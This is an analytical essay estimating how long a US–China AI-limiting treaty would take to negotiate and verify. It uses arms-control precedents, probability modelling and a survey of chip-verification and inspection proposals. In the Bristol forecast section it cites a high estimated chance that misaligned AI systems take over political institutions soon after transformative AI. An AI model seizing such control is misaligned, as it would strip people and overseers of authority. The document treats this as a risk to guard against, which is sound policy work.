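The four years apply only if the two countries negotiate seriously. Guest defines this as bargaining in good faith and wanting a deal enough that they would eventually get one if no catastrophe came first. Guest gave serious negotiations a 40% chance, even after assuming that policy elites and the public in both countries were already alarmed and that campaigners were pushing hard. This estimate multiplies two guesses, a 60% chance that the United States and its allies agree on what to ask for and a 70% chance that serious talks with China follow. Guest looked hard for data on how often countries conclude the agreements they propose, but found none.

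### Problems with the average

The safeguards class has a fifth of the weight but accounts for about two-fifths of the overall average. It is also a poor comparison for an emergency. Countries without nuclear weapons that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to arrange inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the treaty gave them 18 months from the start of talks. The richer ones took more than nine years on average, probably because few of them were in a hurry. Without this class, the average falls to about 3.3 years. There is still a case for keeping it, because it is the only class that measures the time until an agreement is in force, and an AI treaty would be of limited use before then.

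Measurements of negotiating time also start from different events, and this can matter as much as the choice of class. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union formally opened in November 1969 and produced two agreements in May 1972, two and a half years later. But President Johnson had proposed the talks in January 1967, more than five years before the agreements. The two countries were about to announce a date in August 1968 when the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, which delayed the talks until the next presidency.

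Guest counts from even earlier, when the danger is recognized. Guest acknowledges that the data leave out progress made before formal talks, and assumes that frightened governments would start talking within months. That seems optimistic for two rivals, since one may become alarmed before the other. Guest was only about 70% confident that policy elites in China would become alarmed within a year of those in the United States.

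A single dataset accounts for half the weight in Guest's average. Gilligan and Simonelli introduced it in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* (2006) because scholars knew very little about how countries bargain over multilateral agreements. It covered 170 agreements on many subjects and recorded how long the talks lasted, who made the first proposal and how many states took part. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, used 168 of these to test what makes talks longer. Talks on security agreements lasted longer when an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, while talks on other subjects were shorter when one did.

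This is relevant to the 22 leaders' request that the UN consider a body for controlling AI. If governments regard AI as a security matter, a UN proposal might move more slowly than one from Washington or Beijing. But the finding is a correlation. Perhaps governments tend to give international organisations the security problems they have already failed to solve, and those talks would be slow whoever proposed them.

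Some of the five classes in Guest's table overlap. SALT appears in both of the first two, and one of the last two, great-power security agreements, is a subset of the other, multilateral agreements. The average therefore reflects fewer independent cases than it would if the classes were separate. Guest recognised this and used judgement to widen the final range.

### The talks that produced nothing

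Guest's classes all exclude failed talks, because this measure of length requires a signature. For *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control* (2013), Nelson assembled a dataset of 42 arms control negotiations between 1945 and 2010, some of which ended without an agreement.

The longest failed negotiation in Nelson's case studies is the Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions talks, in which NATO and the Warsaw Pact discussed cutting their armies in Central Europe. They met in Vienna from 1973 to 1989 and agreed on nothing. Nelson blames a lack of interest among senior leaders, little sense of threat, and proposals that would have done little to reduce the threat that existed. New talks on much the same subject opened in Vienna in March 1989 and produced the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 20 months, as the Soviet position in Eastern Europe was collapsing.

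Nelson also studied the opposite failure, in which the leaders cared a great deal but had almost no time. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik in October 1986, less than two weeks after the Soviets proposed the meeting. They had no agreed agenda, and Reagan had not consulted the NATO allies. In two days they came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons, but the deal collapsed because Reagan would not accept limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American programme to develop missile defences in space. The negotiations helped lead to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty 14 months later.

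A summit on AI could fail as Reykjavik did. Leaders can agree on a sweeping goal within days, but a dispute over a single programme that one of them regards as vital may prevent a deal, and the United States sees its lead in AI as vital. A failed summit can still save time later, as Reykjavik did, because each side learns how far the other is willing to go.

Guest's method is meant to account for failed talks through its 40% chance of serious talks, so it is wrong to quote the four years on their own. People who say that an AI treaty "would take four years" are assuming that the two countries get past the stage where the Vienna talks spent more than 15 years.

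Even a modest agreement can fail when both sides lack the political will. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023) records that in the second half of 2020 the Trump administration sought only a short extension of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and the talks failed. Two weeks after Joe Biden took office in January 2021, the two countries extended the treaty for five years.

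### Fast treaties and slow ones

Some agreements took months and others more than a decade, which the averages don't show. In the table below, the time for the first three agreements starts at the crisis that prompted them, which is the closest match to Guest's "recognition". For the others it starts at formal talks or a first draft, so their delays from recognition were longer than the table shows.

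| Agreement | Clock starts | Signed | Time to signature | Signature to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification of nuclear accidents | April 1986: Chernobyl | September 1986 | 5 months | 1 month |
| Washington–Moscow hotline | October 1962: Cuban Missile Crisis | June 1963 | 8 months | None |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | October 1962: Cuban Missile Crisis | August 1963 | 9 months | 2 months |
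| New START | April 2009: presidents agree to negotiate | April 2010 | 1 year | 10 months |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | February 2007: Oslo conference | December 2008 | 1 year 10 months | 1 year 8 months |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (SALT) | November 1969: talks open | May 1972 | 2 years 6 months | 4 months |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | January 1994: talks open | September 1996 | 2 years 8 months | Not in force |
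| Biological Weapons Convention | July 1969: British draft | April 1972 | 2 years 9 months | 2 years 11 months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965: American draft | July 1968 | 2 years 11 months | 1 year 8 months |
| INF Treaty | November 1981: talks open | December 1987 | 6 years | 6 months |
| START | June 1982: talks open | July 1991 | 9 years | 3 years 4 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980: working group formed | January 1993 | 13 years | 4 years 3 months |

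The agreements after Chernobyl are the best evidence that a disaster can produce a treaty quickly. The reactor exploded on April 26, 1986. According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), the agency's board called for drafts on May 21, and experts from 62 countries met in Vienna from July 21 to August 15. They drafted two conventions, one on notifying other countries of an accident and one on helping them deal with it. Governments adopted both on September 26, five months after the explosion. The notification convention was in force a month later, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

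The IAEA had already published guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents, and the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the experts used them as the basis for the notification agreement. The Soviet Union, which had the most to be embarrassed about, had helped write the guidelines. It had therefore accepted much of the agreement's substance two years before the accident, when it was only voluntary.

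The conventions also required very little. They obliged countries to tell each other about accidents and set out how to offer help, but did not require safer reactors or inspections. Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet delegation, said Moscow had been slow to disclose Chernobyl because it had not understood the scale of the accident or realised that the contamination would cross its borders. If so, a duty to report might not have made much difference. Governments did not adopt binding obligations on the safety of nuclear power plants until the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, eight years after the accident and after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

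The two agreements of 1963 followed a similar pattern. The hotline was a short memorandum about communications equipment, and neither side gave up any weapons for it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union finished negotiating the test ban in ten days in Moscow in July 1963, but they had started discussing a ban in 1958. In August 1962, two months before the missile crisis, the Americans and the British had proposed a draft covering tests in the air, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, which avoided a long-running dispute over inspections. The test ban therefore took ten days from the start of the Moscow talks, nine months from the missile crisis, or nearly five years from the first discussions.

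The Cuban missile crisis seems to have made American and Soviet leaders willing to sign a limited nuclear test ban that had already been drafted, but it did not lead to the comprehensive ban they had discussed for years. Both countries continued testing underground for decades.

The test ban also had few negotiators. Three governments wrote the text, though the Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit* lists the United States, the Soviet Union and 103 other countries as signatories. Rose and Moser, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 regional trade agreements made between 1988 and 2009 and found that talks lasted longer when more countries took part. Trade talks are a loose comparison for arms control, but extra governments probably slow both for the same reason, which is that each brings its own demands. This is an argument for Guest's preferred route, in which the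 American side arrives as a single bloc.

New START had real limits and inspections, but it was also quick to negotiate because it replaced an earlier treaty, START, under which the two countries had inspected each other for 15 years. START itself took nine years of intermittent negotiation, as If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* notes. Most of the hard work behind New START, which took one year, had been done in the 1980s.

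The treaties that took longer to negotiate required more of governments. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapon, requires countries to destroy their stocks, and lets inspectors into ordinary chemical plants. Diplomats in Geneva began work on it in 1980, and the Soviet Union resisted intrusive inspections until 1987. The Biological Weapons Convention took less than three years because it had no inspections. Governments later negotiated for more than six years to add them, but the talks collapsed in 2001. These two biological weapons negotiations are probably the cleanest comparison available, because they involved the same weapons and most of the same countries, and the main difference was verification.

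Agreements also take longer to negotiate when they have no end date. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2015) found that, in a random sample of agreements on different subjects, they took twice as long as those that expired or were otherwise short-term. A government that knows it can leave in five years has less reason to fight over every clause. Nelson found that agreements with modest aims are signed faster but are less durable. The SALT limits on offensive missiles, for example, took two and a half years to negotiate and were designed to last five.

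CHARTS has nearly all the features that make a treaty slow to negotiate: it is broad, needs intrusive checks, and would have to last. The US–China incident channel of September 2026 looks much more like the hotline, which may be why it took only months. Campaigners have already drafted texts for an AI treaty, but these are not equivalent to the 1984 guidelines, which saved time after Chernobyl because the Soviet government had already helped write them.

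### Whether the past is still a guide

Guest's classes include agreements from as far back as the 1940s, and new arms control agreements with verification have become much rarer since most of those were made. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) covers 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021, nearly 40% of which had no oversight of any kind. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, expired in February 2026 with no successor.

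Wan and colleagues think verified agreements need mutual trust at a moment when both sides feel very vulnerable, and that such a moment existed from the late Cold War until hopes for cooperation with Russia faded. If they are right, Guest adjusts too little for the decline in agreements. It would probably be better to lower the 40% chance of serious talks than to lengthen the four years, because the decline has mainly meant that talks do not start.

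The same researchers think the Convention on Cluster Munitions shows a way around this. In 2007 a group of countries, tired of vetoes in an existing UN forum, started their own process. They agreed on the goal before they began, gave themselves two years, allowed decisions by vote and included campaign groups. They finished on time, and Wan and colleagues count 111 signatories.

The United States, Russia and China did not sign the cluster bomb treaty. It can still do some good without them by attaching a stigma to the weapon. But a single country outside a treaty against loss of control of AI could cause the disaster by itself, and the countries outside would probably be the ones with the leading AI companies. A coalition could write a treaty that the big powers join later, but the 1963 test ban is only a partial precedent, because the big powers wrote it and most of the world joined afterward.

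Some evidence suggests that a shock can still speed up talks. Nelson describes work by the political scientist Daniel Druckman on 34 international negotiations, which found that security talks are especially sensitive to outside events, and that these events cause sudden changes of course that help the parties agree. That fits the European talks of 1989 and the test ban, though in both cases diplomats had already spent years on the subject when the shock came.

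### From signature to entry into force

The feasibility condition includes the time between when a treaty is signed and when it takes effect. Guest gave a 70% chance that, within six months of signature, an AI agreement would be in force or countries would mostly be following it informally.

The table shows how much the time varies between treaties. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the INF Treaty both met Guest's deadline. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years, partly because its terms delayed entry into force until 180 days after the 65th country ratified it. START was delayed while the Soviet Union broke up and three new countries with nuclear weapons on their territory agreed to take part. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and 30 years after governments signed it, several of the 44, including the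 United States and China, have not ratified it.

Verification makes treaty talks longer, but *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that it discourages countries from ratifying afterwards. The study looked at the share of signatories that never ratified each of the 128 agreements. This share had no significant link with the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of rules for settling disputes, or whether the agreement had two parties or many. If anything, it was slightly smaller for agreements with more verification. However, governments that could not accept the inspections may never have signed, and this measure would miss them.

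Andersson Sundén and colleagues think the main obstacle is domestic politics, though they base this on earlier research and individual cases because their own data cannot show it. American treaties need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which rejected the test ban in 1999. China's delays seem to come more from strategic calculation and from bargaining between the foreign ministry, the military and other agencies. In any country, a longer wait makes it more likely that a new government with different views will take office. If recognition came at the start of 2027, Guest's four years would end in January 2031, two years into the next American president's term, so the president who opened the talks would not be the one who signed the treaty.

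Governments can skip ratification by making a political agreement instead of a treaty. The Obama administration did this with the 2015 Iran nuclear deal to avoid the Senate. The deal took effect within months, but Trump withdrew from it in 2018 almost as easily as Obama had joined. An AI agreement made this way could take effect in time but might not last long enough.

Countries sometimes keep to treaties they have not ratified. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the second SALT agreement in June 1979. The Senate never voted on it, but both sides largely observed its limits until 1986. This supports Guest's assumption that frightened governments would start complying before the legal work was finished. However, the two sides could do this because each could count the other's missile silos from space. Compliance with an AI treaty may be harder to check, because it is easier to see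 a data centre than what its chips are doing.

### The chance of finishing in time

Guest described possible negotiating times as roughly lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. Negotiations are therefore as likely to take less than half the median time as more than twice it. The median is four years, with a 5% chance of finishing in under two and a 5% chance of needing more than eight, so the standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, is ln 2 ÷ 1.645, or about 0.42. Together, the median and σ determine the chance of having a signed agreement by any date.

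| Years after recognition | Chance of a signed agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% |
| 2 | 5% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 6 | 83% |
| 8 | 95% |

The first row's odds of one in 2,000 are hard to believe, since four of the twelve agreements in the earlier table took a year or less. Those four were narrower than CHARTS or, in the case of New START, replaced a treaty that both sides knew well. Still, a smooth curve drawn through Guest's middle estimates is a poor guide to the extremes, and the chance of a rushed agreement within a year is surely higher than one in 2,000. The rows from two to six years are more reliable, at least as a statement of what Guest believed.

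The length of the window is uncertain too. For illustration, suppose its median is two years, with a 90% chance that it lies between six months and eight years. No study supports these exact numbers, but the range is wide enough to cover the views of people who expect a runaway process soon after recognition and those who expect slower progress. If the length is lognormal, its σ is ln 4 ÷ 1.645, or about 0.84.

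The treaty comes first when the negotiating time *T* is shorter than the window *W*. If the two are independent, the probability is

*P = Φ( ln(median W ÷ median T) ÷ √(σ_T² + σ_W²) )*

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. With these numbers, *P* = Φ(−0.69 ÷ 0.94), which is about 23%.

Most of that chance depends on the window being long. About 16 of the 23 percentage points come from cases in which it lasts more than four years. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

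| Assumption changed | Chance that the treaty comes first |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| Median window of one year | 7% |
| Median window of four years | 50% |
| Median negotiating time of three years | 33% |
| One extra year for entry into force and first inspections | 15% |
| Long windows tend to go with slow talks (correlation of 0.5) | 17% |

Without the safeguards class, Guest's estimate would be roughly three years, so including or excluding that class changes the resulting probability by about ten percentage points. The formula depends only on the ratio of the two medians, so halving the median negotiating time has the same effect as doubling the median window.

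The correlation in the last row means that talks speed up when time is short, which seems helpful, but also that they drag when there is plenty of time. This removes many of the cases in which a quick negotiation meets a long window. Some correlation of this kind is likely, because the incidents that would make diplomats hurry would probably also come late.

All of these figures assume that the two countries are negotiating seriously. Multiplying 23% by Guest's 40% gives about 9%, or 6% with the extra year for entry into force and inspections. These numbers are rough, but an agreement like CHARTS would be likely to arrive in time only under quite different assumptions. Even a median window of eight years, which would raise the 23% to 77%, would raise the overall chance to only about 31%.

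A narrower agreement could be finished sooner. With a median negotiating time of one year and the same relative spread, it would be completed within the two-year window 77% of the time. But it might not prevent anything, as the conventions after Chernobyl show. The usual response is to use a quick deal to gain time for a slower one.

### The Bristol forecast three years on

The Bristol AI Safety Centre is much more hopeful, estimating at least a 40% chance of enough time to negotiate a treaty. The forecast used Guest's estimate of four years for negotiation, although the forecaster had first guessed one or two, so the difference comes from the warning time each assumes.

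The Bristol forecast describes three ways in which a CHARTS agreement could become useless, and dates each of them relative to transformative AI:

- AI could stop depending on large amounts of hardware, so that controls on chips no longer limited anything. The forecast gave this a 20–40% chance, within two years either side of transformative AI.
- Misaligned AI systems could take over political institutions quickly. The forecast put the chance of this happening within a year of transformative AI at more than 80%.
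- Economies could become too dependent on AI for governments to regulate it, about two years before transformative AI.

The third sets the earliest deadline and is the most doubtful. Governments regulate banks and oil even though economies depend on them. CHARTS would also restrict the training of new systems and leave existing ones running, so a hospital or a bank could keep the AI it already had. The difficulty would be political, because companies and investors who expected better models would fight to get them. If dependence on AI does not rule out a treaty, the deadline moves about three years later, from two years before transformative AI to as much as a year after it.

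Almost everything the forecast expected to bring about recognition by 2026 has happened. It listed incidents of alarming behavior by AI systems, big jumps in ability, legislators hearing about the worst risks directly, and influential people calling for urgent measures. Yet by December 2026 there was still little sign of recognition in either capital, so the forecast was too optimistic about how governments would react.

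Each year without recognition delays the Bristol timetable by a year. If recognition comes at the start of 2027, a working treaty would be ready in the first half of 2032. That would be in time only if transformative AI arrived in 2034 or later, or from about the middle of 2031 if dependence on AI doesn't matter. The long forecasts behind the Bristol paper put transformative AI well after either date, but those of the AI Futures Project do not. Fast economic growth might come some years after AI that outperforms the best experts, but probably not late enough for the treaty to be ready in time.

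Under the author's original guess of one to two years, a working treaty would be in place between the start of 2029 and the middle of 2030. The test ban and New START show that such speed is possible, but in both cases negotiators already had a text or an earlier treaty to work from when leaders decided to hurry, and the United States and China have neither for AI.

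## How long it would take to build verification

Published estimates of how long it would take to verify an AI agreement range from no time to about five years, mainly because they cover different kinds of verification. Inspectors could start counting the chips in a data centre as soon as the government that controls it let them in. But nobody has yet built equipment that rival governments could rely on to show what the chips are doing without revealing a company's secrets or a military's plans.

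### What the parties would have to check

Verifying an agreement to limit AI development means establishing where the chips are, whether anyone is using them for forbidden training runs, and what research people and AI systems are doing with them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking what a country declares and checking for what it might leave out. For declared work, the other side has to confirm that each model came from the training described and passes whatever tests the agreement sets. To rule out undeclared work, it has to confirm that known data centres have no spare capacity for it and that nobody has hidden any chips.

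Negotiators must first decide what counts as a violation. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes the usual approach, a compute threshold above which a forbidden run becomes possible. The parties can state the threshold as total computation or as processing speed, and they must list the types of chip they will track. Baker and colleagues warn that even perfect verification of such a rule might not reduce the danger, because nobody is sure which technical limits would.

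Checking for spare capacity means accounting for chip-hours. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its operator can prove what the chips were doing for 94% of that time, about 4.3 million chip-hours remain unexplained, equivalent to 6,000 chips running all month. Baker and colleagues are concerned about uses of thousands of chips over several months, so a violation could still go undetected.

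In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log the type and computing time of every job they run. They think the basic version could not verify a slowdown, because companies would be under too much pressure to cheat, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

### Finding the chips

Chip accounting starts at the factory, because only a few firms make advanced AI chips. The parties would collect production and sales records, compare them with the chips declared at each data centre, and then send inspectors to count the chips. In a MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to spot. It may also become practical to spread training over many small sites, so inspectors might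 have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips.

The paperwork would resemble existing regulation. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares it to American rules for medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register with the government and submit to inspection.

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025 despite American export controls, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers. A treaty would give inspectors rights inside China that American customs officials do not have, but their initial inventory of chips would have to include those whose owners have reason to hide them.

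Kokotajlo is less worried about hidden projects. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, he estimates that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power sits in large data centres that countries could declare, and that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. But it might keep up if it only needed to copy a model that somebody else had already trained.

Checking chips' locations remotely could reduce the number of on-site inspections. A trusted server sends a message to a chip and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds must be less than about 500 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as novel and on-site inspection as established, though only the inspection is invasive. Scher and Thiergart warn that a chip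 with weak security could be made to give a false location.

Some verification technology may be developed without a treaty. According to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*, a House committee passed a bill in 2026 that would require location tracking on exported advanced chips, and senators put a companion version into the annual defence bill. Enforcing export controls would test the equipment in practice before an AI agreement depended on it.

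### Watching what the chips do

An inspector can't tell from counting chips whether they are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, which are largely independent ways to find out. Three use equipment and three rely on people.

Network taps are devices that record the data passing between chips. The operator declares what work the chips did, and the other side checks the recordings against the declaration, perhaps by rerunning a random sample of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trust. If inspectors rerun only 1% of the jobs and a violation requires falsifying 300, their chance of picking at least one of those is 1 − 0.99^300, about 95%. This assumes that a rerun always exposes a false declaration, and researchers have not yet achieved that against a determined state.

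Sensors outside the chips could measure electricity use and similar signals, which inspectors could use to estimate the data centre's total work. If the declared jobs account for only 80% of that work, inspectors know that some work was not declared. Engineers could fit taps and sensors to existing data centres.

The third layer uses security features built into the chips, which could record the chips' activity. These features offer the closest view of that activity, but each government would have to trust chips that its rival might have designed or made, and insecure chips might need replacing.

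Much recent work tries to avoid the need for trusted chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic between a data centre's computers and the outside world at the single point where the connection leaves the building. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a MIRI working paper, describes a system that engineers could quickly add to existing data centres, even for verification between rival states. The version on the LessWrong forum, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, sets a realistic standard for such a system, requiring that inspectors be very likely to catch any evasion large enough to matter and that the system not make the data centre easier to hack.

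A simpler option is to limit how chips can work together. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast connections within each group but only a slow connection to the rest of the data centre. Each group could still produce text for customers, which needs little outside traffic. Training a large model would be very inefficient, because the groups would constantly need to exchange large amounts of data. Inspectors would need to see the cables and keep watching them, but would not need to see any code.

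What the equipment must be able to do depends on what the agreement allows. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes inference-only verification, which checks that chips only run permitted models, from checking that training stays within agreed limits. Inference-only checks are probably easier and would suit a complete pause on training. Lui warns against putting all the effort into them, because a longer agreement that permitted some training would need the harder checks.

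Restrictions on research are even harder to check, since a new idea can be sent in an email. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests reviewing the methods and data that developers use for training on monitored chips. If inspectors found a forbidden method, they could stop the developer from using it on the largest computers, but they could not stop people from thinking of new methods or trying them in an undeclared data centre.

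### Learning from people

The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence gathering by national agencies. They need little new technology and have precedents in other kinds of arms control, so Baker and colleagues think they could be the quickest to set up. They might also reveal a secret data centre, which equipment installed in declared data centres cannot do. However, nobody knows how effective they would be. Interviews work less well if employees can lie convincingly, and a violation involving a few loyal people is less likely to leak than one involving thousands.

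Inspectors would be scarce. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari report in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspectors would also have to keep revising their procedures, because AI abilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months.

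A deal between two countries could begin without a new international organisation. In the data that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, countries in two-party treaties inspected each other 95% of the time. Under the INF Treaty, 30 Americans lived for 13 years beside a missile factory in the Russian town of Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

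### What could be ready, and when

Few researchers attach dates to individual mechanisms, so the groups in this table are a judgement based on how they describe the work remaining.

| Readiness | Mechanism | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Now, given access | Inspectors counting chips, with cameras between visits | Takes many people and does not show what the chips are doing |
| Now | Satellite images, intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers | Uncertain results |
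| After months | Outside auditors reading companies' logs of computing jobs | Exposes secrets, and companies could falsify entries |
| After months | Slow connections between groups of chips | Stops permitted training as well as forbidden training |
| After years | Network taps and sensors that can withstand a hostile state | Most of the analysis and security testing remains to be done |
| After years | A data centre that both sides trust, for rerunning jobs | Each side must be able to inspect the whole building and its equipment |
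| After years | New chips with secure monitoring built in | Developers must redesign chips and replace old ones |

The verification mechanisms that are ready now mostly show where chips are, while those that need years of development mostly show what the chips do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable" but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot be continuous. It also cites an assessment that the strictest form of AI auditing, designed to catch active deception, is not yet feasible.

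Governments would not necessarily have to wait years for a treaty. David (in Somerville) (2026) points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres turn back on. David claims no expertise, but the point is sound, because it is much easier to check that a building is using no electricity than to check what its computers are calculating. The lead time for the equipment therefore mainly affects how expensive a treaty would be. Few governments would accept one that switched off AI services their economies relied on.

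### The published estimates

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concluded that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. According to its summary table, nobody could verify such rules if they took effect today, but it would be possible after five years of serious effort. Engineers would have to design and install special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres, and the parties would have to build a data centre that both could verify, where they could run checks without exposing private data.

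The Oxford estimate deliberately assumes difficult conditions:

- Developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms rapidly increase what a given number of chips can do.
- Armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to cover even that secret work.

An agreement that left out military systems might therefore need less time. But five years of serious effort would require money, staff and political backing that did not exist when the report came out. Harack and colleagues expect only a limited ability, even after five years, to verify rules on AI-enabled weapons, which move around and which armies would not want foreigners to examine.

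Baker and colleagues drew on 18 expert interviews and gave no overall date for when verification would be ready. They found plausible ways to address every problem they identified, but concluded that a determined state could probably get around the equipment-based layers until researchers made substantial progress. The remaining work includes designing taps, building secure enclosures and developing tests for faked data.

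Scher and Thiergart think that most methods need years of research and development, though one version of a tamper-resistant device that sits beside a chip could be ready for installation in under two years. They also identify steps that take "serial time", meaning engineers must do them one after another. Security testers cannot attack a device before it is built, and its designers cannot fix the flaws before the testers find them. If a project needs 24 months, and 12 of those are for manufacturing and repeated testing, adding designers could not shorten it to less than 12.

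Scher and Thiergart's list of projects to start early includes tamper-resistant devices, trusted data centres and chip tracking. Chip tracking gets harder with delay, because inspectors may later have to find every untracked chip sold. Yet Scher and Thiergart, like David, think that physical access can often replace missing technology, and that governments could probably verify many agreements very soon if they were willing to allow that access.

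Whether equipment delays a treaty also depends on how long the talks take, because engineers and diplomats can work at the same time. Suppose the equipment takes three years to develop and one more to install, and installation starts once both the treaty and the equipment are ready.

| Length of talks | Start of equipment work | Time from recognition to working verification |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | At recognition | 5 years |
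| 4 years | 2 years before recognition | 5 years |
| 1 year | At recognition | 4 years |
| 1 year | 2 years before recognition | 2 years |

If talks take the four years that Guest estimated, developing the equipment early saves no time in this example. Preparation matters most when frightened governments reach a quick agreement. The example leaves out the important possibility that having the equipment would change how long the talks take.

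### The people building it

The field of AI verification began in 2020, when researchers from companies, universities and think tanks called for ways to check claims about AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The first workshop on verifying AI treaties, held several years later, drew about 40 people. Cankaya describes it in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* and calls the field "still tiny and bottlenecked by talent and funding". Participants knew of almost nobody in mainland China working on the subject.

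In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers attended *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), organised by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. This suggests the field is growing, but the workshop covered evidence about AI systems in general, so many attendees may not work on treaties. In August, Perrigo's TIME article *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (2026) still described "a small group of engineers".

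Nobody seems to have published a total for the field's funding, but using the results would cost much more. According to the interview with Kokotajlo, initial monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and monitoring would permanently add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. These costs are small compared with what companies spend on AI, so money would probably not be the main obstacle once governments had decided to act.

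Two pilots were under way in 2026. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a system that records the traffic of a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and reruns some of the work to check it. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. These descriptions come from the developers, and the pilots cover only a few racks, with far fewer chips than a data centre of 100,000. Still, the adversarial tests are a good sign, because they cannot start until there is real equipment to attack.

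Governments could speed this up before deciding whether they want a treaty. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for IFP, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend developing verification tools faster, even though they are not certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm. They argue that the method of pacing they favour would be impossible to carry out without preparation.

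### Sending inspectors instead

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* think the tools for slowing AI are still missing, but Choussat and Khoja (2026), who work at the Center for AI Safety, disagree. Their paper, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argues that a slowdown needs no new technology because governments could send people to watch the companies directly.

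Under a proposal called whole-lab inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with permission to read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, but not to change anything. Most of these records already exist, since AI companies save logs of their experiments and often record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could use AI systems to search the records and then question staff about anything suspicious.

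Such access would let governments enforce detailed rules. To stop AI systems from running research on their own, for example, inspectors could first check whether the jobs that use the most compute are experiments to improve models. They could also limit how long AI agents work without supervision and forbid agents from starting training runs. Choussat and Khoja think this alone could support a slowdown of many years while engineers develop better tools.

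An obvious objection is that inspectors could spy, since they would see nearly everything a company knows. Choussat and Khoja answer that these secrets are already easy to steal. Employees move between companies, important discoveries circulate on internal chat systems, and a state can bribe insiders or hack computers. They are probably right that secrecy is weaker than companies would like. But inspectors would still learn more than spies, who get only part of the information, late and at some risk. Inspectors would have open access and could ask questions. If the agreement collapsed, a country that was behind could use what it had learned to catch up, so the leading country would give up some of its lead at the start of the agreement.

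Inspectors inside known companies also cannot see hidden sites. Choussat and Khoja propose finding these by auditing chipmakers, comparing sales with declared stocks, and checking satellite images and electricity use. These checks would probably detect a very large project, but the smuggling estimate suggests they would miss smaller ones, at least until inspectors had worked through the existing stock of chips.

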